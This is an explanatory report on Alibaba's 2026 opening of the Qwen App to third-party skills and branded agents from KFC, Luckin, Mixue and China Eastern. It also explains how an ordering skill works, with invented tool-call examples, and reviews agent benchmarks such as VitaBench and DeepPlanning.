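# Third-party agents and skills in Alibaba's Qwen App

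## What Alibaba announced in June 2026

The Qwen App, called Qianwen (千问) in China, is the consumer AI assistant of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group. People type or speak to it as they do with ChatGPT, and it can also run errands such as finding a route, hailing a car or ordering lunch. In the first months of 2026 it relied mainly on Alibaba's own businesses for those errands. On 3 June 2026 Alibaba announced that it would let other companies offer their services inside conversations with the assistant. Four companies featured in the announcement and the reports on it: KFC; Luckin Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain; Mixue, a Chinese chain selling low-priced tea drinks and ice cream; and China Eastern Airlines.

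A company could take part by supplying a skill or by running a branded agent. A skill is one packaged ability, such as placing a pickup order, that Qwen uses when a request calls for it. A branded agent is a conversational assistant under the company's own name, with its own space inside the app. A customer who wants a burger talks to Qwen throughout when using a skill, but talks to KFC's assistant when using a branded agent, and KFC decides how that assistant presents itself and what it handles. On 3 June customers could use only the skills. Much of the press coverage was unclear about this, and some of it misidentified what Alibaba had opened.

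### Language models, agents and skills

A language model is a program that produces text using patterns it has learned from an enormous amount of existing text. It can answer a question or draft a letter, but on its own it can't buy a coffee, because it has no connection to the shop.

An agent connects a model to outside software. The model breaks a request into steps and sends a structured message to the software, which returns data or performs an action. The model then uses the result to choose the next step. For a coffee order, the outside software might be a store finder, then a menu, then a payment service. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, publishes Qwen-Agent, a toolkit for writing agents. According to its documentation, the toolkit draws on instruction following, tool use, planning and memory. The assistant in the Qwen App is an agent in this sense, and a KFC agent would be another.

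A skill is smaller than an agent and does not hold a conversation by itself. *阿里千问全面开放第三方 Agent 和 Skill，肯德基、瑞幸等首批接入* (钟, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site IT168, uses KFC as an example, in which the agent represents the brand and its skills are ordering, looking up stores, recommending coupons and reminding customers to collect their food. This is a fair picture of where Alibaba was heading, but in early June the public could not talk to a KFC agent. Customers talked to Alibaba's assistant, which used the ordering skill KFC supplied.

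### Live, in testing and planned

Alibaba published its English statement, *Qwen App Opens Its Ecosystem to Third-Party Agents*, on Alizila, its own news site. Ke wrote there that KFC was the first restaurant brand to go live and had connected all of its more than 13,000 stores in China for ordering, payment and pickup. A user could ask for a two-person meal under 60 yuan (about $8.80) at the nearest KFC, and the app would choose the store, estimate the pickup time and apply membership discounts and coupons at checkout.

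Ke placed Luckin only among the companies testing agents, but Chinese reports from the same day indicate that its services, like KFC's, were already live. 陈 (2026), in *千问向第三方Agent、Skill全面开放*, cited the app's official social-media account as saying that Luckin, KFC and China Eastern were already providing services through skills, and that users could try pickup orders at Luckin and KFC. The fullest Chinese account, 东方财富网's *阿里千问向第三方Agent开放，肯德基、瑞幸首批接入* (2026), a newspaper story republished by the finance portal East Money, matches this. Caixin's *Alibaba Opens Qwen AI to Third-Party Services in Push for Agent Dominance* (2026) does too, reporting that users could already find nearby stores, get meal suggestions within a budget and place pickup orders.

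China Eastern had a skill, but it is uncertain how much a passenger could do with it on 3 June. The Chinese reports include the airline among the companies with a working skill, as does Wu, a reporter for the technology site TechNode, who wrote of "selected services". But the examples of things users could try that day were pickup orders at the two food chains. 钟 mentioned flight queries, and Ke described only a future China Eastern agent that would put together itineraries from a traveller's plans and preferences. The reports do not establish that anyone could buy a ticket.

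| Status on 3 June 2026 | Service | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Live, through skills | Pickup orders | KFC, Luckin Coffee |
| Live, through a skill | Some travel services, extent unclear | China Eastern Airlines |
| In testing | Branded agents | KFC, Luckin Coffee, China Eastern Airlines, Mixue |
| Planned | A platform through which companies connect skills and agents | Open to all companies |
| Planned | Agents that store preferences and offer help unasked | Companies that run branded agents |

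Most of the colourful detail in the coverage concerned the last row of the table. Alibaba said that agents would have long-term memory and could act before a user asked, for instance by sending travel reminders, suggesting repeat purchases or warning that loyalty points were about to expire. In its Luckin example, an agent anticipates the midday queue and advises the customer to order early. Ke wrote that the agent would advise ordering an hour ahead. 沈 (2026), in *千问全面开放第三方入驻，微信AI智能体箭在弦上，AI大模型竞争迎来下半场*, said half an hour and used wording that could suggest the agent was already operating. The example illustrated a planned service, and Caixin accordingly listed customised, proactive agents under future updates.

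Several Chinese headlines used the phrase "fully open" (全面开放), but reports differed on what it meant. 陈 reported that all companies could connect skills and that branded agents would follow, while 东方财富网 put both in the future. The difference mattered little in practice, because Alibaba had not yet launched the platform for connecting either one, which it promised for the near future. Until then, "all companies" described who would be eligible, and the working services came from a handful of large brands that had already been through the process with Alibaba. 徐 (2026) reported in *千问开放平台上线 顺丰、自如、盈米基金、天鹅到家等首批接入* that the platform opened on 10 August.

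### Whether Mixue was live

Reports disagreed most about Mixue. *Alibaba's Qwen AI App opens to third-party agents including KFC, Luckin, Mixue*, a Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, could easily lead readers to conclude that Mixue was available, because it said the move "will allow" users to buy from and interact with custom agents from the three chains. 钟 also counted Mixue among the first partners without saying which were live. Yicai Global (2026), a Chinese business news service, reported that all four companies were beta-testing, which is accurate for the agents but omits the skills already running.

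Wu reports that all four companies were beginning tests and that three of them, China Eastern, KFC and Luckin, had launched services through skills. This fits Ke's statement, in which Mixue is among the first to test the agent feature and only KFC has gone live. It also fits the Chinese reports, although their list of live services may be incomplete because the three names are followed by 等, which can mean "and others".

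On 21 July, 中华网's *蜜雪冰城接入千问APP，可实现AI点单、支付、取餐* (2026), from a Chinese news portal, reported that Mixue had recently connected to the app with a skill for pickup orders. A user could now ask for an iced lemonade at 70% sugar, to collect in person, and Qwen would recommend a store and place the order. Before that, Qwen users could order Mixue drinks only through Alibaba's instant-delivery service on Taobao. So on 3 June Mixue was testing an agent but had no live skill of its own.

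Before June, the assistant could already offer outside brands' products because those brands sold through Alibaba's marketplaces. The skill newly let a brand connect its own service directly to the app, as Mixue did with drinks for pickup at the counter.

### The app, the models and the cloud platform

"Qwen" is the name of both an app and the family of language models that power it. On 20 May, two weeks before opening the app, Alibaba (2026) presented one of these models, Qwen3.7-Max, and described it as built for long jobs with many steps. Software developers can build products on the Qwen models without using the app. They access the models through Alibaba Cloud, the group's computing business, whose developer platform is called Qwen Cloud.

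The word "skill" is also ambiguous. On 26 May, at a conference in Singapore, Alibaba Cloud announced products for developers and businesses, including a portal that repackages functions of more than 60 cloud products as skills (Alibaba Cloud, *Model, AI infrastructure updates, AI-native platform and agent products released*, 2026). An agent can use these skills to manage a database or a company's security settings. They have no connection with ordering at KFC, but Alibaba introduced them under the same name eight days before the app announcement.

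Alibaba opened the Qwen app, offering other companies a way to reach the people who use it. The announcement did not change who could use the Qwen models or on what terms. Some reports got this wrong. 钟 wrote that Alibaba had opened the agent and skill interfaces of the Tongyi Qianwen (通义千问) large model, a longer name that Alibaba still uses for the model family. Yicai Global similarly described outside developers as building and running agents "on the AI model platform".

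When Alibaba previewed its next model, Qwen3.8-Max, in July, 中华网 reported that people could use it through a cloud subscription, a programming tool and a product for office work. The Qwen App was not among them.

### The app before June

When Alibaba opened its AI app to outsiders, the app had been called Qwen only since November 2025, according to a headline in DIGITIMES. The Taiwanese trade publication later published *Alibaba opens Qwen to KFC, Luckin Coffee, and airlines* (Li, 2026).

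Alibaba then spent about six months connecting its own services. The largest step came on 15 January 2026. Sun (2026), in *Alibaba's Qwen App Launches AI Shopping With Full Ecosystem Integration*, reported that the app now worked with the Taobao marketplace, the Alipay payment service, Taobao's instant delivery, the travel agency Fliggy and the map service Amap. Alibaba opened this integration, with more than 400 service features, to all users for testing. The Standard dates the connection of Qwen with Taobao to May, which seems to conflict with Sun's account unless the May step extended an existing link. By June, according to the app's product lead, dozens of Alibaba agents covered maps, ride-hailing, shopping and instant delivery. The arrival of KFC and Luckin added outside suppliers to a system that Alibaba had until then tested largely on its own businesses. It came a day after press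 reports that Tencent was testing an agent inside its messaging app WeChat.

Alibaba used the Spring Festival (Lunar New Year) holiday, which fell between the January integration and the June opening, to get people to try the new functions. Caixin's summary, which the outlet labels as AI-generated, puts the marketing campaign at $441 million. Social Agent's *AI应用春节福利活动、社媒热度及营销策略分析* (2026), also machine-written, gives the figure as 3 billion yuan and describes a "treat" campaign of free food, drink and entertainment. Users placed 10 million orders for free milk tea in the first nine hours, and the app rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps. Machine-written summaries are weak sources for details like these, though the two agree on the budget.

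The app had 166 million monthly users by March, according to Caixin's summary, and had added 126 million of them since the start of the year. That implies it had about 40 million at the end of 2025, so roughly three-quarters of its March users arrived during the quarter of the giveaway.

### What Alibaba's usage figures count

Alibaba supported the June announcement with its own figures. 东方财富网 reported that more than 130 million people had tried having an agent do things for them in the app during the Spring Festival. This figure counts everyone who used the function at least once, so someone who claimed a free milk tea in February and never came back would presumably count the same as someone who has ordered lunch through an agent ever since. It does not show how many orders people completed, how many they paid for in full, or how many users returned after the promotion ended.

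About 140 million users had been drawn to AI-driven shopping by February. Alibaba did not explain how this group relates to the one in Ke's statement. The two probably overlap heavily, so adding them together would be a mistake.

The other headline figure is daily use, which Alibaba's product lead put at over a hundred million service conversations a day (上亿次). The English statement gives it as "over 100 million daily engagements for lifestyle services". The count almost certainly includes many requests lighter than orders, such as asking for directions or comparing products. If the app still had about 166 million monthly users in June, 100 million conversations a day would be roughly 0.6 per user per day, or 18 a month. That would be implausibly many purchases for an average that includes people who open the app only once.

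Alibaba credited both the daily conversations and the February shopping users to services within its own group. The February figure also dates from months before KFC or Luckin offered a skill in the app. These numbers are reasonable evidence that many people were willing to try errands by conversation, at least when some of the errands were free, but they don't measure demand for outside companies' skills. Ke's statement gives the number of KFC stores on the system but not the number of orders placed through it.

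## How a skill turns a request into an order

Alibaba's own example is an order for a two-person meal under 60 yuan from the nearest KFC. Here, as in Wu's version, the customer picks up the food. The customer says one sentence and approves the result. In between, the software has to complete roughly ten steps, most of which depend on the step before.

Alibaba's announcement described what the customer sees but not the messages that pass between Qwen and KFC. The sequence below is therefore inferred from how similar agents usually work.

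### From a sentence to a basket

The model starts by turning the sentence into requirements. The brand, number of people, price limit and collection in person are explicit. "Nearest" is also a requirement, but the app can't apply it until it has the customer's location.

Qwen then has to fill in what the customer left out, such as the pickup time, whether either person dislikes spicy food, and whether the 60 yuan has to cover drinks. It can get some of this from the phone and perhaps some from past orders, but it has to ask for the rest. Every question makes the assistant slower to use, and after four or five the customer would be better off using KFC's own app. A sensible rule is to ask only when the answer would change the order. The pickup time would change it, because the store may be closed or still serving breakfast.

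Qwen then compares the request with short descriptions of the available skills and picks the one that fits. This customer named KFC, so the choice is easy. If the customer had asked only for "fried chicken", Qwen would have to choose a company, which is as much a commercial decision as a technical one.

With the skill selected, Qwen reads the phone's location, requests a list of nearby stores from KFC's system and drops any that are closed or don't take pickup orders. It then requests the menu of the nearest remaining store. Each of these requests is a tool call, a message naming a function and the values to run it with. The model only writes the message. Other software, called a harness, sends it to the outside system and passes the answer back to the model.

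A tool call for the menu might look like this. The example is fictional, including the store, the function names and every price.

```json
{
  "tool": "kfc_get_menu",
  "arguments": {
    "store_id": "SH-0417",
    "order_type": "pickup",
    "pickup_time": "12:20"
  }
}
```

And this might be the response, again with invented prices:

```json
{
  "store_id": "SH-0417",
  "checked_at": "11:52",
  "items": [
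    {"id": "A1", "name": "Wrap, fries and cola", "price": 29.0, "in_stock": true},
    {"id": "B2", "name": "Burger, fries and cola", "price": 34.0, "in_stock": true},
    {"id": "C3", "name": "Sharing box for two", "price": 65.0, "in_stock": true}
  ],
  "coupons": [
    {"id": "K8", "discount": 8.0, "minimum_spend": 65.0, "expires_at": "12:00"}
  ]
}
```

The response contains data but no recommendation, so Qwen or KFC's software still has to work out which combinations feed two people for less than 60 yuan.

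| Combination (invented prices) | Menu price | Coupon | To pay | Under 60 yuan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wrap meals | 58 | Below minimum spend | 58 | Yes |
| One wrap meal and one burger meal | 63 | Below minimum spend | 63 | No |
| Two burger meals | 68 | 8 off | 60 | No, exactly 60 |
| Sharing box | 65 | 8 off | 57 | Yes |

Although the sharing box is the most expensive item on the menu, it is the cheapest way to feed both people. An agent that excluded everything above 60 yuan before looking at coupons would miss it. Ordinary code can instantly check every combination on a short menu without arithmetic errors. A language model doing the same arithmetic in text is usually right, but an order total has to be right every time. Where possible, it makes sense to leave the total to KFC's software and use the model to interpret the request.

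Qwen now shows the customer the meal, the store, the pickup time and the final price. Every call so far has only looked something up, so there is nothing to undo. Lookups make up much of the work in services like this. In *VitaBench*, He, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a simulated food-delivery service to test agents for Meituan, the Chinese delivery company. Only four of the service's 20 tools change anything.

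Once the customer agrees, Qwen sends the call that does change something:

```json
{
  "tool": "kfc_place_order",
  "arguments": {
    "request_id": "7f3a-01",
    "store_id": "SH-0417",
    "items": [{"id": "C3", "quantity": 1}],
    "coupon_id": "K8",
    "approved_total": 57.0,
    "pickup_time": "12:20"
  }
}
```

KFC's system can use `approved_total` to refuse the order if the price no longer matches what the customer saw, and `request_id` to recognise when the same order is sent twice. The customer must also approve the payment before KFC's system returns an order number and a pickup code for Qwen to display.

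### What is in a skill

Alibaba Cloud's developer guide *Agent Skills* sets out one format developers can use to tell a model what a skill is for and how to use it. The guide documents the cloud product, and the Qwen App's format may differ, but the app also has to pick the right skill from a growing collection.

In the cloud product, a developer uploads a ZIP file of up to 10 MB that contains a text file named `SKILL.md`. The text file starts with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, followed by the instructions. An agent always has the description available and uses it to decide whether a request calls for the skill. It loads the instructions only after deciding to use the skill.

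A pickup skill for KFC might look like this in Alibaba Cloud's format. The text is invented.

```markdown
---
name: kfc-pickup-order
description: "Finds nearby KFC stores in China, reads their menus and places
  orders for collection. Use when the user names KFC and wants food or drink to
  pick up, including requests with a budget or a number of people. Do not use
  for delivery, other restaurants or complaints about an earlier order."
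---

Get the user's location before searching for stores.
Check opening hours and stock before suggesting a meal.
Show the store, the items, the pickup time and the final price.
Do not place the order until the user has approved all four.
```

Loading a skill's instructions only when they are needed keeps the model's input short. For an assistant with 200 skills, the descriptions alone could total about 200,000 characters. The full instructions could be many times longer, and nearly all of that text would be irrelevant to a lunch order.

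The drawback is that the agent chooses a skill from a short description. If KFC's description left out budgets, the agent might pass over the skill even though it can handle them. Alibaba Cloud's *Skill*, a guide to the company's Model Studio service, recommends that a description cover the inputs the skill accepts, the operations it performs, the phrases that should trigger it and when not to use it. In the guide's example, the description of a spreadsheet skill includes a user who casually mentions "the xlsx in my downloads" and excludes jobs that should end in a Word document. A restaurant's description would also need exclusions, because a message such as "I had KFC yesterday and felt ill" contains the brand name but should not start an order.

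The two guides differ on updates. Under *Agent Skills*, a developer attaches an exact version of a skill to an agent, and later uploads don't affect the agent. Under *Skill*, agents move to the newest version automatically once it passes a review that takes about two minutes. A restaurant's agent fixed to an old version might keep following the rules of a promotion that has ended, while automatic updates would spread a careless edit to every customer within minutes. Prices and stock should therefore come from a fresh tool call each time, not from the skill's instructions.

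### Where an order goes wrong

The first problem is that a request can be ambiguous. If the customer has not said when they want to eat, Qwen can ask or assume they mean now. Tests suggest that agents assume too readily. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Meituan's original test, included tasks in which the agent had to notice that a fact was missing and ask the customer or look it up. Anthropic's Claude models averaged 27.4 out of 100 on these tasks, against 46.0 on tasks about applying the customer's known preferences. Models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai had similar gaps. The agents often went ahead with incomplete information. They also tended to choose popular or highly rated items over ones that suited the customer. At KFC, that could mean ordering the best-selling spicy burger for someone who never orders spicy food.

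Prices and stock can change while the customer is deciding. In the invented example, Qwen reads the menu at 11:52 and the coupon expires at noon. A customer who approves the meal at 12:05 would owe 65 yuan for the sharing box, which is over budget. Qwen can avoid this by checking again just before ordering and going back to the customer if anything has changed. This requires one more call and occasionally a second question, which the customer may find annoying.

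An agent can also get a price wrong after looking it up correctly. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a type of error in which the agent retrieves a price of 100 yuan and then writes 150 in its plan. Comparing the total on the customer's screen with the total in KFC's system would help catch this error, which a more up-to-date menu wouldn't prevent.

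Coupons come with conditions the customer may not have read. A discount might apply only to members, at certain stores or above a minimum spend, and the customer's best coupon might be in a KFC account they haven't linked to Qwen. An agent that quotes the discounted price before checking these conditions may have to raise it at the last step, after the customer has decided to order.

The skill can choose the wrong store. The phone may report a position one street away, or the customer may be at work and want a KFC near home. The nearest branch in a straight line could be across a river or behind the ticket gates of a railway station. Some of these mistakes matter less for delivery, because a courier makes the trip, but a pickup customer discovers them at the counter. Showing the address and walking time before the customer approves the order would prevent most of them.

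A lost confirmation is rarer and more awkward. Suppose the customer approves the meal, Qwen sends the order, and the connection drops before KFC's reply arrives. Qwen then can't tell whether the kitchen has the order. Sending it again may produce two meals, and giving up may leave a paid meal waiting for someone who thinks the order failed. The `request_id` field lets KFC's system treat the second message as a copy and return the original order number. This matters with agents because He and colleagues found that most of them repeated a failed tool call instead of trying something else, which is harmless for a menu search but can duplicate an order.

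Approvals can be unclear too. A reply such as "Looks good, but can we swap one cola for water?" approves the order and changes it, so an agent that acts only on the approval will order the wrong drink.

### How small errors add up

If a task has *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed is *pⁿ*. Ten steps at 98% give 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one order in five would contain a mistake. At 95% per step the figure falls to 60%, and at 99% it rises to 90%. For a ten-step order to come out right 95% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.5% of the time.

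Removing steps helps about as much as improving them. Five steps with a 98% success rate each have about a 90% chance of all succeeding, the same as ten steps at 99%. This is a good reason for KFC's software to do several things in one call, such as finding the nearest open store and returning its menu.

The 98% is an assumption, not a measurement of KFC's skill. The formula also treats errors as independent, when in practice one can cause another. A wrong location produces a wrong store and then a wrong menu, but the customer gets one bad order, not three. Nor does the formula account for mistakes that customers catch. If customers notice half of the faulty orders on the confirmation screen, the share of orders that go through with a mistake falls from 18% to 9%. They will spot a wrong address or a missing drink more easily than a cheaper meal that Qwen never showed them.

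### VitaBench

VitaBench is the closest published test to the kind of ordering Qwen offers. It has 400 tasks, divided equally between delivery, services at a shop or restaurant, travel booking, and combinations of the three, and agents have 66 tools in total. Meituan's researchers wrote each task from several real customer requests and filled the databases with real and synthetic shops and products, including many that meet all but one of the requirements.

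A second language model plays the customer. It has a personality, such as impatient or anxious, and reveals its requirements gradually, some of them only if the agent asks. Another model then grades the conversation against a checklist, with items such as a restaurant within 500 metres, and the agent passes only if it satisfies every item. When He and colleagues compared the grader with human judges on one set of conversations, its pass-or-fail verdicts matched the judges' for 95% of the tasks.

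In the first results, from September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 did best on delivery tasks with 54.0%, and OpenAI's o3 led the combined tasks with only 30.0%. Agents attempted each task four times. GPT-5 completed 85% of the delivery tasks at least once and 23% all four times. If every task had been equally hard for it, those figures would have been about 96% and 9%. So GPT-5 was dependable on some tasks but usually failed at others. A plain lunch order is probably a task it can complete reliably, though nobody has shown this for KFC.

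VitaBench also counts the points in each task where an agent has to reason about a requirement, which allows a rough check on the compounding formula. The last column below applies the formula in reverse to find the success rate per point that would produce the average score.

| VitaBench tasks, 2025 | Reasoning points per task | Average success, all models | Implied success per point |
|---|---|---|---|
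| Shop or restaurant | 5.6 | 42.1% | 86% |
| Delivery | 7.4 | 38.0% | 88% |
| Travel | 9.7 | 20.7% | 85% |
| Combined | 10.3 | 16.2% | 84% |

Success on whole tasks drops by more than half from the top row to the bottom, while the implied rate per point barely changes, which is the pattern compounding would produce. Four averages can't establish the cause, and the travel and combined tasks also involve more tools, but the number of decisions seems to matter more than the size of the catalogue. The shop and restaurant tasks had about four times as many products as the delivery tasks, yet agents completed them at a higher rate.

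Scores have risen since then. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) reran all 400 tasks in October with several combinations of model and harness, again with four attempts at each task.

| VitaBench tasks | Best average, September 2025 | Best average, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| Shop or restaurant | 56.8% | 62.8% |
| Travel | 37.8% | 52.0% |
| Combined | 30.0% | 43.3% |

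No single system has the top score in all four groups in either column. DeepSeek V4 Pro, running in DeepSeek's own harness, did best overall in October, averaging 54.1% across the four groups and completing 79.3% of the tasks at least once. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small Qwen model, scored between 22.9% and 31.2%. None of the systems used the strongest models available by the end of 2026, so the best scores now are probably higher.

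The harness made a large difference to scores. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a lighter model, averaged 38.0% in one harness and 49.1% in another. A Qwen model's score alone is therefore not enough to judge how well the Qwen App performs, because Alibaba has built its own software around the model.

In every combination, at least 98% of the runs ended normally, without a crash or an unusable result, even where most of them failed the task. So when an agent gets an order wrong, the conversation usually still ends normally.

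Qwen's larger models do better than the small one. Mind Lab, a developer of agent models, ran VitaBench on seven models for its *Macaron-V1* (2026). Scores ranged from 55.2 to 61.2, with Qwen3.7-Max first and Mind Lab's own model second. But GPT-5.5 scored 55.8 there and only 46.6 in October's tests by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues. Part of the gap may come from the grader, since Mind Lab had to use a different judge model because the original was no longer available. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7*, the announcement of Qwen3.7-Max, reports the same problem and a third judge. Rankings within each set of results are meaningful, but differences of a few points between sets are not, so the progress since 2025 in the table above is also approximate.

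Scores are lower on VitaBench 2.0, which simulates 56 customers with more than 2,000 preferences between them. The agent has to infer these preferences from past conversations and purchases. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 50.3% and completed 33.7% of the tasks on all four attempts. In Mind Lab's later tests, with one attempt per task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 50.2 and Qwen3.7-Max scored 47.6. Even when the researchers gave the agents the right preferences, Claude and DeepSeek models averaged only slightly above 50, because the agents often failed to act on them.

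### DeepPlanning

DeepPlanning covers bigger jobs than a KFC order, which needs only one basket from one store. The agent has to produce a complete plan whose parts all fit together. DeepPlanning has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks in English. For travel, the agent uses nine tools to plan a trip of two to seven days, minute by minute and within a budget. Some of the travel data came from Fliggy and Amap, two of the Alibaba services already connected to the Qwen App. For shopping, the agent uses 15 tools to fill a basket with synthetic products, subject to sizes, ratings, shipping times, stock and coupons. It returns the basket as structured text, much like the KFC order above.

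The Qwen team adjusted the data so that each task has exactly one best answer. A program scores the travel plans, although a language model first converts them into a standard layout. Scoring by program avoids VitaBench's dependence on a particular judge.

The test scores partial and complete success separately. In the first results, from January 2026, GPT-5.2 earned 85.8% of the available credit for its travel plans, but only 35.0% of the plans were free of errors. A single mistake, such as exceeding the budget or scheduling a visit to a closed museum, was enough to make a plan fail. In the shopping tasks, the model found 84.8% of the right products and filled 54.2% of the baskets correctly.

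On 3 March 2026, Qwen changed several shopping tasks in *DeepPlanning*, corrected some wrong answers and updated the leaderboard on the *DeepPlanning* page. GPT-5.2's shopping score rose to 61.4%, so some of its apparent failures in January were probably faults in the test. In September, *HyperMCTS* (2026) added results for a method in which the agent searches through alternative courses of action before choosing one.

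| System | Date of result | Correct travel plans | Correct baskets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 61.5% | 56.2% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | March 2026 | 35.0% | 61.4% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with added search | September 2026 | 33.8% | 60.8% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | March 2026 | 26.3% | 48.9% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | March 2026 | 5.9% | 61.6% | 33.8% |

Adding search greatly improved the travel results. Without it, Qwen3.6-27B earned 74.2% of the credit and produced a fully correct plan only 10.4% of the time. In shopping, the model with search outscored Claude Opus 4.6, as *HyperMCTS* notes, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had both scored slightly higher in March. Search takes extra computing for every request, which would be easier to justify for planning a week's holiday than for ordering a burger.

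Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5, 60 of them from shopping. The most common fault was failing to fit the whole plan together. In shopping, this included missing the combination of items and coupons with the lowest final price. The model also missed limits that the user had not mentioned, such as when it tried to book a flight for four people with only two tickets left.

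These scores shouldn't be read as failure rates for KFC orders. GPT-5.2 made about 224 tool calls per travel task, while a pickup order might need half a dozen. KFC's menu is also short, its software can do the sums, and the customer can check the order before paying. The travel results are more relevant to the itinerary-planning agent promised for China Eastern. By these measurements, reliable itinerary planning is much harder to promise than a correct lunch order.

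### Trials in the app

There is little evidence from the Qwen App itself. Wu gave the KFC request as an example of what a user could ask and did not report placing the order. The closest source to a hands-on trial is ITBear's *千问智能体一周实测* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, billed in its headline as a week of testing. It describes using four services, none of which sells food. The article is promotional throughout and does not name a tester, give the number of tasks tried or state whether anyone sponsored it.

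When the tester looked for a flat in Tiantongyuan, a district of Beijing, the agent of the property company Beike returned listings with the age of the building and the distance to work. Without being asked, it also said that some flats pay the higher commercial rates for water and electricity. The agent of Yingmi, an investment-fund platform, recommended two strategies for a steady return of 5–8%. When the tester later asked about a popular fund, it said the fund conflicted with that goal. A car-hire agent from the transport company Hello completed a booking inside the conversation and applied a coupon automatically. With the courier SF Express, the tester could change the details of a shipment midway without starting again, which is the same kind of problem as swapping the cola.

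If accurate, these accounts show that the agents found missing details and handled changes at least once each. They don't show how often the agents fail. The article reports no failures, though a week of real use without any would be remarkable.

The article's two statistics are harder to believe. It reports that the time from request to confirmed booking was 67% shorter than in a conventional app, and that 83% of users found the agents made their lives noticeably more efficient, but it gives no sample size or method for either figure. It also appeared on 10 August, the day the Qwen Open Platform opened, so the tester either had early access or did not spend a week using the public version.

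## How a company connects and runs its own agent

Before collecting a parcel, a courier needs details such as both addresses, the contents and when the sender will be in. Qwen can ask for these on behalf of a courier's skill, but if the courier runs a branded agent, that agent asks for them and the courier controls far more of the conversation.

A skill usually gives the company only the values that a function requires, such as a store number and a list of items, while an agent can receive the customer's own words. If a customer writes, "It's my grandmother's vase, so please be careful," a courier's agent could suggest stronger packaging. A skill with fields only for weight and address would lose the remark unless Qwen acted on it. However, a company that runs an agent has to maintain an assistant that can handle whatever people type, including complaints and questions about its competitors.

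| | Skill | Branded agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | Alibaba | The company, if it connects an agent it already has; possibly Alibaba, if the company builds one on the platform |
| Who writes the persona | Alibaba | The company |
| Who holds the conversation | Qwen | The company's agent, in its own space |
| Who can start the conversation | The user, by asking Qwen for something | The user, by calling up the agent; Alibaba plans agents that make the first move |

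In June, 沈 reported that a branded agent could also complete a sale within the conversation. The row on who runs the model is partly an inference, because Alibaba has not said where each company's model runs.

### What the Qwen Open Platform provides

The Qwen Open Platform (千问开放平台), which opened on 10 August 2026, lets companies connect services to the Qwen App on phones and PCs and to Alibaba's AI glasses. According to 徐, a company can create an agent through the platform or bring one it already runs. Alibaba supplies user accounts, AI payment and a connection for orders, so a small company does not have to build these itself.

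To connect an existing agent, a company uses what 徐 called a "standardised protocol" (标准化协议), a shared format for messages between Qwen and the agent. One-click authorisation and end-to-end testing are meant to speed up the process.

徐 listed the one-click authorisation among the tools for developers, so it probably lets a company approve the link between its agent and Qwen in a single step. This is separate from a customer's permission. The courier SF Express can't look up a user's parcels until it knows which SF account is theirs, and the launch reports don't explain how customers link their SF accounts to Qwen.

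End-to-end testing means testing the whole path, from the customer's request to the record in the company's own system. For a courier company, a useful test would be to place a trial order, change the address, cancel the order and then check that no driver is on the way.

The platform also includes ready-made interface components and templates. A courier's agent could use them to show a form with the pickup and delivery addresses, the price and a confirm button, which is easier to check than a paragraph of text. Templates should also make agents from different companies look alike, so a customer who has booked a parcel delivery would recognise the confirmation screen when hiring a car.

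Users reach an agent by typing @ and its name in a conversation, or by tapping a dot-shaped icon in the top right corner of the screen. TechNode's *Alibaba Adds Scheduled Tasks and Office Assistant to Qwen App* (2026) reported that the app had also gained an agent marketplace by 7 August, without describing its contents. The marketplace would be a natural place to list branded agents, but reports of the launch three days later mention only the @ and the icon.

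The launch reports omit much of what a company would want to know before investing in an agent. They don't name the protocol. They describe the platform as open to partners and developers but don't specify whether a company needs a Chinese business registration or a licence for its trade. They also don't give the rules for reviewing a new agent, the time a review takes, or the grounds on which Alibaba can remove an agent. Removal is a practical concern because Alibaba had announced it would end the app's feature for user-made agents on 15 July, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026).

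A developer looking for the missing rules could easily confuse the app's platform with 千问云开放平台, which Alibaba's cloud business runs, because the two names differ by one character, 云 ("cloud"). The documentation index of 千问云 covers access to models, a command-line tool and a set of eight skills for developers' own agents. The cloud platform does not set the terms for offering an agent to Qwen App users.

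### A2A and the agent card as a likely model

Alibaba has documented a way to connect outside agents to a different product, and the Qwen App may use a similar method. Alibaba Cloud's *Third-party agent integration* is a guide for developers who build assistants with its multimodal interaction suite. These assistants can call outside agents through version 0.2.5 of Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol from Google. This subsection describes only the cloud product, and it applies to the app only if the app's unnamed protocol works the same way.

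The connection begins with an agent card, a file in which the outside agent's developer sets out what the agent does and how to reach it. The developer enters the card's address in Alibaba Cloud's console. A courier's card might look like this, with invented contents:

```json
{
  "name": "Parcel courier",
  "description": "Books parcel collections, estimates prices and tracks parcels.",
  "url": "(secure address of the courier's server)",
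  "version": "1.0.0",
  "protocolVersion": "0.2.5",
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true},
  "security": ["apiKey"],
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "send-parcel",
      "name": "Send a parcel",
      "description": "Checks the item, estimates the price and books a collection.",
      "tags": ["courier", "parcel", "collection"],
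      "examples": ["Send a document to Shanghai"]
    }
  ]
}
```

Most of the fields are required, and a card must list at least one skill. In A2A, a skill is only a description of something the agent can do. The request format has no field for choosing a skill, so the assistant sends the user's message to the agent as a whole, and the agent decides what to do with it. With the KFC skill, by contrast, Qwen chooses the function to call.

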